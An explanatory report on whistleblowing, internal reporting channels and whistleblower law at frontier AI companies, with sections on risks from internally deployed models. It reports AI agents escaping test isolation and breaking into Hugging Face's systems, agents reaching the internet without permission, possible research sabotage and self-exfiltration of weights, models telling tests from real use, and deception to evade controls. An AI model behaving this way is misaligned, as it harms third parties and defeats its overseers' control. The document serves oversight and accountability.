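# Whistleblowing and outside monitoring at AI companies

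## What outsiders cannot see, and how information gets out

Whistleblowing and outside monitoring are the main ways outsiders learn of dangers inside an AI company. They matter most at the frontier developers, the few companies (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Employees there are the first to learn what a new model can do, how it behaves in tests and whether colleagues followed the company's safety procedures. The companies publish some of this information but withhold much of it. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) told the state's governor that key areas of the industry suffered from "systemic opacity", with gaps in public knowledge of safety practices, security and testing. They recommended a package of whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and public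 disclosure.

### Between training and release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of developing a model. Staff collect and clean data, then pre-train the model on it, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples and rewards for good outputs, alternating training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. A version saved at any point in this process is called a checkpoint. After post-training, engineers connect the model to tools, filters and an interface, and people start using it. The users may be the public or only the developer's own researchers, who have the model write code, run experiments or generate training data for its successor.

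A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Someone assembles tasks, sets the conditions (which tools the model gets, how long it may reason, whether its safeguards are on), runs the model and grades the output. ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill that OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026, has 898 tasks, including 198 for which no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer until that July. A run produces a score and a much larger set of records: the tasks, settings, transcripts and grading. The score means little without these records, because the same model may do far better with more time to reason, and an early checkpoint may differ from the version on sale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, and notes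 that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

### Why the risk starts before release

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, argues that a developer can endanger the public just by possessing a powerful AI model or using it in-house. Thieves may take the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Employees may misuse the model in secret. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision, may pursue goals that nobody gave them, for instance by sabotaging research or copying their own weights out of the company. Testing a model just before launch, as car makers crash-test a car before selling it, comes too late to prevent these harms. METR instead compares powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands precautions long before anyone has a product.

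An in-house model can be more dangerous than a public one, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). It often has access to training infrastructure, security controls and private code, and staff may run a "helpful-only" variant without the filters used in the public version. It is also usually more advanced than anything the public can use. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Competition has probably shortened these intervals since GPT-4, but companies often do not disclose them.

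In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to a research model that the company had never intended to release. A rule requiring tests before release would not have applied to that model, and the harm occurred during testing itself.

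METR still regards tests before release as probably necessary, and it acknowledges that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft. Delaney and colleagues think that an outside hacker would find an internal model no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. Internal use therefore seems to add more to the risk from staff and from the models' own behavior than to the risk from intruders. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November 2026 that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, as Daily Sabah reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* (2026).

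Regulation has mostly followed the product-safety pattern. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that legal duties attach mainly at external release, and that internal use lacks the public scrutiny that often pushes companies to fix visible problems. Outside assurance has the same gap, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice ask for some reporting on internal use, but Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither specifies what information a company should disclose about it.

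### What only insiders know

Charnock and colleagues sort the missing information into capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. In practice the facts that an outsider would most want, and cannot get unaided, look like this:

- Unpublished test results, and the existence of a capability at all. OpenAI kept the work that became o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months.
- Skipped or shortened procedures. In April 2025 insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of flagship models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders, includes this among 16 anonymous disclosures that it compiled from public sources without asking the companies for their side.
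- Incidents. METR has documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly violated the intentions of their developers or users, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026).
- Security weaknesses. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, with the company's permission, and found several new vulnerabilities.
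- Everyday practice: how many hours an agent works without human steering, what share of changes to the training code a human expert reviews, who has access to the strongest model.

Some of the reasons companies stay silent are good. Details of internal use can reveal research strategy to competitors, and details of safeguards can help an attacker or a misbehaving model get round them. Charnock and colleagues think companies could address most of these concerns by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties, though they concede that this would not remove a company's fear of looking bad. Legal protection for secrecy predates the current models. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article about biased algorithms, Katyal (2019) argues that intellectual property law shields proprietary software from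 scrutiny, and proposes whistleblower protection as a counterweight.

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders argue that insiders have a smaller information advantage than one might think. Buck guesses that a job at a frontier developer would currently tell him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The advantage is limited because companies compartmentalise, employees know little about rival firms, and competition pushes companies to release models quickly. This is one man's estimate, and he regularly talks to company researchers, so a regulator or an ordinary reader would be much further behind. The estimate also concerns general understanding of the field, and a particular concealed incident may never become public. Buck expects the gap to widen if AI speeds up AI research,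 because a company with a secure lead would feel less pressure to release its best models.

### Whistleblowing and its neighbours

The usual definition of whistleblowing comes from *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985). Current or former members of an organisation blow the whistle when they disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to do something about them. Whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice alone. They may stay anonymous, and reporting may be their job, as it is for an internal auditor.

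Scholars at the time disagreed about the recipient. Some counted only disclosures outside the organisation. Near and Miceli counted internal complaints too, reasoning that to report wrongdoing to anyone signals that somebody knows and means to stop it. Their wider reading suits AI companies: in all six of the named cases that AIWI documents, from AI and the wider technology industry, the insider tried internal channels first. At a frontier developer the definition also has to stretch to dangers that break no law. A safety test cut from months to days may violate nothing except a promise. (The legal protection for people who report is often narrower than the concept.)

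Shane Jones, a Microsoft employee, was a whistleblower by any of these definitions. He took his concerns about violent and sexualised pictures from the company's image generator to the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate.

Internal dissent is disagreement with a decision, and it need not reveal anything that colleagues do not already know. Axios reported in November 2026 that some insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted the training of new models to stop. Arguing this with colleagues is dissent, but telling a reporter about unsafe behaviour in an unreleased model would be disclosing information from inside the company.

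Leaking means passing confidential information to outsiders without permission, whatever the motive. An anonymous warning to a journalist can be both a leak and an act of whistleblowing. But Buck mentions researchers who occasionally volunteer what sound like important trade secrets in conversation, which is leaking but not whistleblowing.

Near and Miceli borrow Albert Hirschman's contrast between "voice" (speaking up) and "exit" (leaving). A person who quits quietly uses only exit. Jack Poulson used both. He spent about a month asking for explanations inside Google about Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, then resigned and campaigned against it in public. A public resignation may reveal no new facts, and outsiders then learn only that someone with access is alarmed.

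A company can also authorise its employees to talk to an outside assessor. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI arranged for METR to speak with its staff. Employees may discuss confidential matters in these talks, but the company can set the limits.

### The channels, and five questions to ask of them

*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* distinguishes three recipients for a whistleblower's disclosure: the employer, a government body and the public. Inside the company, employees can report to a manager, a compliance office, a hotline or the board. In government, they can report to an agency or official who may be able to investigate. Employees who go public usually go to a journalist, though they can also speak directly, as signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter did. Information can also get out without a whistleblower, through outside assessors and the company's own publications.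 Outside assessors are organisations independent of the developer that test its models or examine its practices. The company's publications include the system card, a report on tests and safeguards that accompanies a new model.

None of these is best for every purpose. Five questions help in comparing them:

1. What can the channel see?
2. How soon does it see it?
3. Who can check what comes out?
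4. Who can block it?
5. What follows from a finding?

In the Hugging Face case, an OpenAI team noticed in late May 2026 that agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not recognise what was going on. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and the victim was the first to disclose it publicly, on July 16. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models on July 20 and announced this the next day. An employee who had understood the signs in May and found someone able to act on them would have given warning weeks before any other source.

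More detailed accounts came on August 26, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of their own. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only July 7 to 13. They had extensive access to material from that week, including about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI's report covered a longer period, but Forlini found no code in it and no copy of the prompt that researchers had given the agents, so readers had less evidence to check. Hugging Face's earlier report did include code and evidence from its own systems. OpenAI could have prevented the METR and Redwood investigation by not inviting them, but it had no such control over Hugging Face.

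OpenAI itself decided how to respond. It quarantined the main model's weights, delayed some training runs and tightened its monitoring. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to open the most serious ones to independent investigation. Potential whistleblowers also care whether reporting leads to action. In a 1981 survey of US federal employees that Near and Miceli cite, about 80% of respondents named the prospect of getting results as one of the two things most likely to make them report wrongdoing, and about 40% named protection from retaliation.

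## Reporting a concern inside the company

Most whistleblowers first raise their concerns inside their organisation. In 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays awards for tips, told Congress that three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter internally. AIWI cites this figure in *AI Companies*, an open call for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies.

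Someone with a concern at a frontier developer has good reasons to report it inside the company first. The people who receive the report can stop a test or hold back a launch the same day, and they know the system well enough to judge whether the concern is sound. But the company also decides who investigates the report, what the reporter learns and whether anyone else ever hears of it.

### Before the report

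A report needs enough detail for someone else to check it. OpenAI (2026) warns staff in its Raising Concerns Policy that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. For a concern about a model, the useful details are the version or checkpoint, the date, the test or safeguard involved, what happened, who decided to go ahead, and which law, policy or public promise the decision broke, if any. The reporter should separate what they saw from what they suspect. They do not need to be certain, since OpenAI protects anyone with a reasonable belief.

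Deciding where to keep the notes is harder. OpenAI treats taking documents out of its IT systems as misconduct unless the law protects it, and does the same for unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, an allegation they dispute.

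AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) mainly advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious. Employees usually cannot enforce an internal policy in court, because US technology companies generally reserve the power to dismiss staff at will. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that more than nine in ten whistleblowers in retaliation cases against companies under US federal law had reported internally. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most people who report at all start inside the company, but it does show that people who use the approved channel can still get into trouble.

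Insiders who are unsure of the technical facts can consult independent experts before reporting a concern. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets them ask questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

### What happens to a report at OpenAI

AIWI rates OpenAI's 13-page policy, dated January 12, 2026, as the most comprehensive that any frontier developer has published. It applies to employees, interns, agents and contractors. Under the policy, OpenAI handles misconduct and "AI safety concerns" quite differently.

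At OpenAI, misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or creating a health or safety risk at work. An employee can report it to a manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, a hotline that takes anonymous reports by voice or in writing. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns an investigator, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team, who gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. Unless circumstances are unusual, the person who made the report gets an update within 30 days of making it. In some cases, including retaliation and harassment, the company may contact that person again 30 to 45 days after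 the investigation closes.

An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, for example because of a gap in testing or weak safeguards against a known misuse. OpenAI would rather have staff raise these concerns in ordinary discussions of research and launches, since judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone who is uncomfortable with that, or has tried it without success, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance then consults experts on the subject and tries to establish whether the right people are deciding, or have decided, with sufficient information. It does not open a formal investigation. If the right people do have sufficient information, Compliance may stop there. Otherwise it may take the matter to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The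 person who raised the concern is told when the review has ended, but OpenAI sets no deadline for that.

This is a defensible way to handle disagreement, because whether an evaluation was thorough enough is a matter of judgement that a workplace investigator would be badly placed to settle. The procedure is much weaker when the right people had all the information and still made a reckless decision.

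AIWI listed the new deadlines among the policy's main improvements, but they apply only to misconduct. How OpenAI classifies a report therefore matters, and the categories overlap. OpenAI gives noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an example of a safety concern, but it counts an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct. An employee who believes a breach was deliberate has good reason to write that down and name the rule, because a misconduct case comes with an investigator and a 30-day update.

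OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gets safety concerns "as appropriate", and the company may share certain other issues with the board's Audit Committee, but no report reaches the board automatically.

Since September 2026, OpenAI staff have had another way to report cases in which a model departs from its intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose these cases. Any employee may flag a case for review by the safety and alignment teams, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, with no fixed timetable for complex ones. An employee may therefore see a public result, which the Raising Concerns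 Policy does not offer. The framework covers what models do, so a complaint that managers ignored a model's behaviour would presumably still go to Compliance.

### What California requires

California's SB 53 obliges some developers to run an anonymous internal channel. The duty falls on a "large frontier developer", one that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has over $500 million in annual revenue. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, gives the main requirements:

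- The company must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee can report anonymously. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- The employee must believe in good faith that the information indicates either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency duties.
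- The company must update the person who made the disclosure every month.
- Every quarter it must update its board on the disclosures and its responses to them.

This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Many things that would worry a safety researcher don't meet this definition. LawAI fears that the threshold will deter people from reporting, because the exact harm from a new kind of risk is so hard to estimate.

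It is also unclear who is covered. It could be everyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the part of the safety team that works on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks any employee can most likely use the channel to report a violation of law. Contractors have no such right, although developers often hire them to test models.

A further trap lies in the wording. Good faith is enough to use the channel, but the ban on retaliation protects only those with "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. If someone reports honestly on thin evidence and the company breaches their anonymity and punishes them, they may have no claim under this law. (SB 53 also protects certain reports to the state's attorney general and to federal authorities.)

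AIWI compared OpenAI's policy with the statute and found no commitment to monthly updates or to quarterly reports to officers and directors. It also did not find the required notice of employees' rights or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, and the law binds it either way, but an employee who has read only the policy will not know to expect monthly updates. OpenAI goes further than the law by not limiting the anonymous channel to covered employees.

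The number of companies the duty binds is uncertain. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only one large frontier developer, OpenAI, from public information. Three days later, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that California and EU rules govern.

### What the other developers offer

Much of what outsiders know about the other companies comes from a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The table combines the companies' November 2025 answers with OpenAI's current policy and what the others have made public.

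| Company | Public text | Concerns covered | Anonymous reports | Who has protection | Detail on retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Breaches of law or its safety framework, other credible safety concerns, pressure to lower standards | Yes, with technical protection | Employees, interns, agents, contractors | Penalties for those who retaliate |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | As OpenAI, plus misleading statements about AI | Yes, with technical protection | Also former staff, research partners and suppliers | Penalties and a procedure for investigating claims |
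| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | As Anthropic | Yes, with technical protection | As Anthropic | As Anthropic |
| xAI | None | Breaches of law | Yes, no technical protection specified | xAI employees | None specified |

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three routes for staff: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful use, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting potential violations of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The published policy covers only the anonymous channel. Reports go through software from an outside supplier, NAVEX, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework. AIWI notes that research partners and evaluation organisations also seem able to use the channel, which would be unusual and valuable, since they may see problems that employees have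 stopped noticing. Anthropic had not released the policies that cover other breaches of law.

Of the three companies that answered the survey's question about deadlines, two had none. The third promised to acknowledge a report within 7 days, give an update within 30 and reach an outcome within 90, and allowed the reporter to go to the board or a regulator if it missed those deadlines. OpenAI has since added the deadlines for reports of misconduct.

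xAI told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that its policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees". The same is true of most staff policies, including the ones that other companies publish.

Meta did not take part in the 2025 survey. That November, the Future of Life Institute gave Meta's policy an average score of 2.2, against 4.7 for Anthropic, 4.8 for OpenAI, 4.9 for Google and 1.0 for xAI, with individual items scored out of 10. By July 2026, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) described Meta's scores for policy quality as reasonable but found that the company's conduct undermined them. Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who had written a critical memoir, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her case did not concern AI safety, but an employee deciding whether to trust an internal channel would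 still take note of it.

### The campaign to publish

AIWI's call, launched in 2025, distinguished levels of openness. At level 0, a company discloses only that a policy exists. At level 1, it publishes the policy, including the reporting channels, the people protected, the investigation procedure, the deadlines and the rights the policy creates. At level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs: how many reports it received and resolved, how many people complained of retaliation or left after reporting, how satisfied reporters were, and what independent reviews found.

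Of the six companies that AIWI examined, only OpenAI had reached level 1. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral were at level 0, with no published policy. In January 2026 AIWI still listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having no published policy, while Anthropic had released its policy on breaches of the RSP. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had given Meta 8 out of 10 for accessibility, so the assessment of Meta depends on which documents are counted. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's new policy about performance figures or regular reporting on the system.

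Publishing a whistleblowing procedure reveals no trade secrets, and companies in other industries do it routinely. AIWI cites Heineken and the chip-equipment maker ASML, as well as a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Outside criticism can also improve a policy. AIWI sent OpenAI objections to OpenAI's 2024 policy and later judged that the revision at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it had begun the rewrite before the feedback arrived.

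A published policy can still be a poor one. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* raised the suspicion that the first version of OpenAI's policy, which followed a damaging public row, was partly public relations. AIWI's inference that companies with private policies are unlikely to have stronger systems is also doubtful, because Google's mostly private procedures scored about the same as OpenAI's public ones, although Google's score relied heavily on its own account of them.

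### Whether staff trust the channels, and whether using them helps

AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that a large share did not know or understand their company's internal system. One said that even asking about the procedures was uncomfortable. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using them. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblower charity may be warier than their colleagues, so we cannot infer from the interviews how common these fears are.

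A company could use an anonymous survey to find out whether its staff feel safe raising concerns. The Future of Life Institute suggests that good practice means at least 70% of staff agreeing with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear" and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. None of the institute's entries for the nine companies it graded in July 2026 cites such a survey.

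The best evidence that internal channels do some good comes from other industries. Stubben and Welch, in a 2020 study that AIWI cites, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. Firms with more internal reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts. An empty hotline may therefore be a bad sign, since it can mean that staff do not trust it.

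This finding should be applied to AI cautiously. It is an association, and well-run firms may both attract more reports and break fewer laws. Fines and lawsuits also capture only wrongdoing that the law already recognises and that a court or agency eventually notices. A developer could run a dangerous internal test without breaking any law, and the study's measure would miss it. Patterns can also appear across two million reports even if most are minor, but at a frontier developer the report that matters may be the only one of its kind, and the channel has to work for that report.

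### Where a channel breaks down

If an employee complains that a research director cut a safety test short, the person who usually receives such complaints may be that director or someone who reports to them. The legal department may not be a safe alternative. The National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group that AIWI quotes, warns that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no obligation to pass a complaint to the government. OpenAI has given Compliance the coordinating role, but AIWI could not tell how independent that team is of Legal, HR and the executives, and it found no way for staff to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

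The remedy is to name a substitute for everyone who receives complaints, in case a complaint is about that person. An independent director would receive complaints about the chief executive and could hire outside investigators. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all told the Future of Life Institute that their whistleblowing functions could investigate senior managers and bring in outside experts without approval. If so, these functions already have the power they need, but staff lack a way to reach them that bypasses the person they are complaining about.

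Anonymity depends less on software than on how many people could have written the report. OpenAI cannot see the metadata of a message to its Integrity Line, and it can question the sender without learning who they are. These are useful protections, but they do little for someone on a team of five who objected to the same decision in a meeting the week before. The company can ask the reporter which details would identify them and pass those on only with consent. OpenAI promises this in its appendix for the European Union but not in the main policy. The company can also have an outside intermediary restate the facts, or examine several teams at once so that the inquiry does not point to one of them. Giving more employees access to test records would also increase the number of possible authors, but companies restrict access partly to prevent leaks and may not be willing to loosen those limits.

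OpenAI tells people who report a safety concern when the review has finished, but AIWI found no way in the policy to appeal the result. Outsiders can't tell whether the company rejected a report after careful review or neglected it. Neglect can harm everyone involved. At Alibaba, which also develops AI models, an employee publicly accused a manager of sexual assault in 2021 after the company ignored her internal complaints. According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba dismissed the manager and, some months later, the employee.

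A company can avoid much of this by giving written reasons that answer the facts in the report and by letting the reporter appeal to someone who had no part in the decision. Deadlines help if the reporter can go higher when the company misses one. SB 53's monthly updates partly serve the same purpose for the employees they cover because, as LawAI points out, a reporter who finds the company's response inadequate can follow up, outside the company if necessary.

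## Finding out whether the law protects a report

Anyone who has reported a danger, or is thinking of doing so, needs to know whether the law lets their employer punish them for it. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that no US federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has protected workers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing, and states have added their own laws. Courts sometimes rule that a dismissal violated public policy, but an employee can rarely predict whether they will.

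Whether the law protects a report depends on who makes it, what it is about, what they believe about it, whom they tell, and which contract they are under. It makes sense to check these in that order, because failing on any one usually means the report isn't protected. Someone whose report is protected can still face retaliation, but they then have a legal claim, which they must prove.

### California

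Most people who build frontier models in the US work in California, so the state's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, matters most. It covers employees in every industry who report information to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a violation of a law or regulation.

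California's law applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job, according to the wording in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*. This helps safety evaluators, whose job is to report dangers. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that in states without such a rule, an employer can argue that an evaluator was only doing their job and so made no protected disclosure. California also forbids employers to punish someone because they believe that person might report, according to CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*.

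The law's main gap is that it does not protect reports of dangers that break no law. LawAI gives the hypothetical example of a company whose tests show that a model, with a little effort to get around its safeguards, is extremely effective at helping someone make a bioweapon. If the company releases the model anyway and the release violates no law, section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who tells the government.

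SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, fills part of this gap. It added a section to the Labor Code that applies to every frontier developer, including those too small to be required to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe this, and may report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee who can investigate.

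Each part of that test excludes somebody. Covered employees are those who deal with the risk of a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
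- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition unprecedented and a high bar.

The danger must be of a kind and size that the law's definition covers. The threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would therefore not qualify, and hundreds of deaths at different times and places might not either. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out, whatever its scale. The final wording still leaves out an example that LawAI devised for an earlier draft of the bill, in which a model gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives.

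The two California laws also list only a few recipients for protected reports. Neither explicitly protects telling the public, even in an emergency, and the term "federal authority" may not include a member of Congress.

Many employees have a better route through the company's own promises. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Breaching either duty violates the law, so any employee can report it under section 1102.5, whether or not they count as covered. A danger that was not illegal when it arose can therefore become reportable once the company misdescribes it or skips a step its framework requires. Before approaching an agency, an employee should compare what they know with what the company has published.

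Neither law covers contractors, although LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for a single company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. The state's fine for retaliation is also a weak deterrent, since the maximum is $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue at which a frontier developer counts as large. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the employer far more.

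### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has no whistleblower section. An earlier version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, had a section on employees' rights. It would have banned retaliation against staff who disclosed AI risks, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*.

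The loss matters less than it seems because New York's general law is already broader than California's. According to the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects anyone who reasonably believes that an employer's practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The section doesn't require a violation of law, a minimum number of deaths or a particular job title. Former employees and individual contractors qualify, and reports can go to a supervisor or a public body, which expressly includes Congress and its members.

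New York, unlike California, protects an employee who goes to a public body only if they first made a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allowed a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. The exceptions include cases where there is an imminent and serious danger to the public, or where the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy or hide evidence, or already knows about the problem and will do nothing. Someone relying on an exception should write down at the time why it applies.

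Illinois has enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. A Senate amendment of May 2026 copied California's whistleblower terms almost word for word, including the definitions of covered employee and catastrophic risk, and added the state's emergency management agency to the recipients of reports. The Illinois law requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, as California's SB 53 already does, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the channel as an advance on California.

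A general law again provides the more useful protection. Illinois's Whistleblower Act already covers employees who tell a government agency or a supervisor about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it requires only a good-faith belief. From January it will also forbid retaliation for disclosing in good faith "any violation" of SB 315. Unlike the Act's other main clauses, the new clause doesn't specify who must receive the information, so an employee could argue that it covers telling a journalist. No court has had the chance to consider that argument, so relying on it would be rash.

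### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which member states have put into national law, protects a much wider group. It covers current and former employees, job applicants, the self-employed, volunteers and people who work for contractors or suppliers. It also covers relatives and colleagues who might suffer because of the report. LawAI notes that SB 53's own protections do not cover family members. Under the directive, the person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, and may report internally or directly to a public authority.

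Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The report has to concern a breach, so a danger alone is not enough. But breaches include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, as well as conduct that is plainly unlawful. The AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a company that ignores a grave danger from such a model may be in breach. The main doubt is whether this covers models that a company uses only in-house, because the Act's duties mostly apply to models on the EU market.

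The Directive also protects public disclosure in limited circumstances. The person may go public if an authority received the report and failed to take appropriate action in time. They may also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little.

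British law can protect a report even if nobody has broken a law. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a worker may report a present or likely danger to someone's health or safety. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show this danger and that disclosing it is in the public interest. "Worker" includes agency staff and many contractors.

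The conditions are stricter for reports to outside bodies than for reports to the employer, and stricter still for reports to journalists. A worker who tells the employer has no further conditions to meet. For reports to outside bodies, the government keeps a list of "prescribed persons" and the matters each one handles, and the worker must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive, for dangers to the public that arise from people's work, and members of the House of Commons. A worker who tells a journalist must also not act for personal gain, and going to the press must be reasonable in all the circumstances. Normally the worker must also have reported elsewhere first, or have reason to fear retaliation or concealment, though the Act relaxes this for an "exceptionally serious" failure.

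The British test for protection uses the word "likely". In *Kraus v Penson Finance*, an appeal tribunal held that a "likely" breach of a legal duty meant one that was probable, or more probable than not. If tribunals read the word the same way for dangers to health, a worker who thinks there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe may not meet the test.

### What the contract says

Confidentiality agreements usually forbid employees to share company information with outsiders, and non-disparagement agreements forbid them to criticise the company. US courts sometimes refuse to enforce these agreements against genuine whistleblowers. But few employees want to risk a lawsuit to find out, so an agreement can keep them silent even if a court would eventually strike it down.

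OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public in May 2024, required departing employees to accept broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or give up their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. LawAI notes that the terms would have stopped them from ever criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of publicly known facts. After the news broke, OpenAI apologised, promised to leave the provisions out of future contracts, and released most former employees from their non-disparagement terms.

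Current and former staff responded with the "Right to Warn" letter, and their lawyers sent the SEC a complaint, which the press reported in July 2024. The lawyers argued that OpenAI's agreements broke securities rules by failing to exempt reports to the SEC. They also alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to awards for tips.

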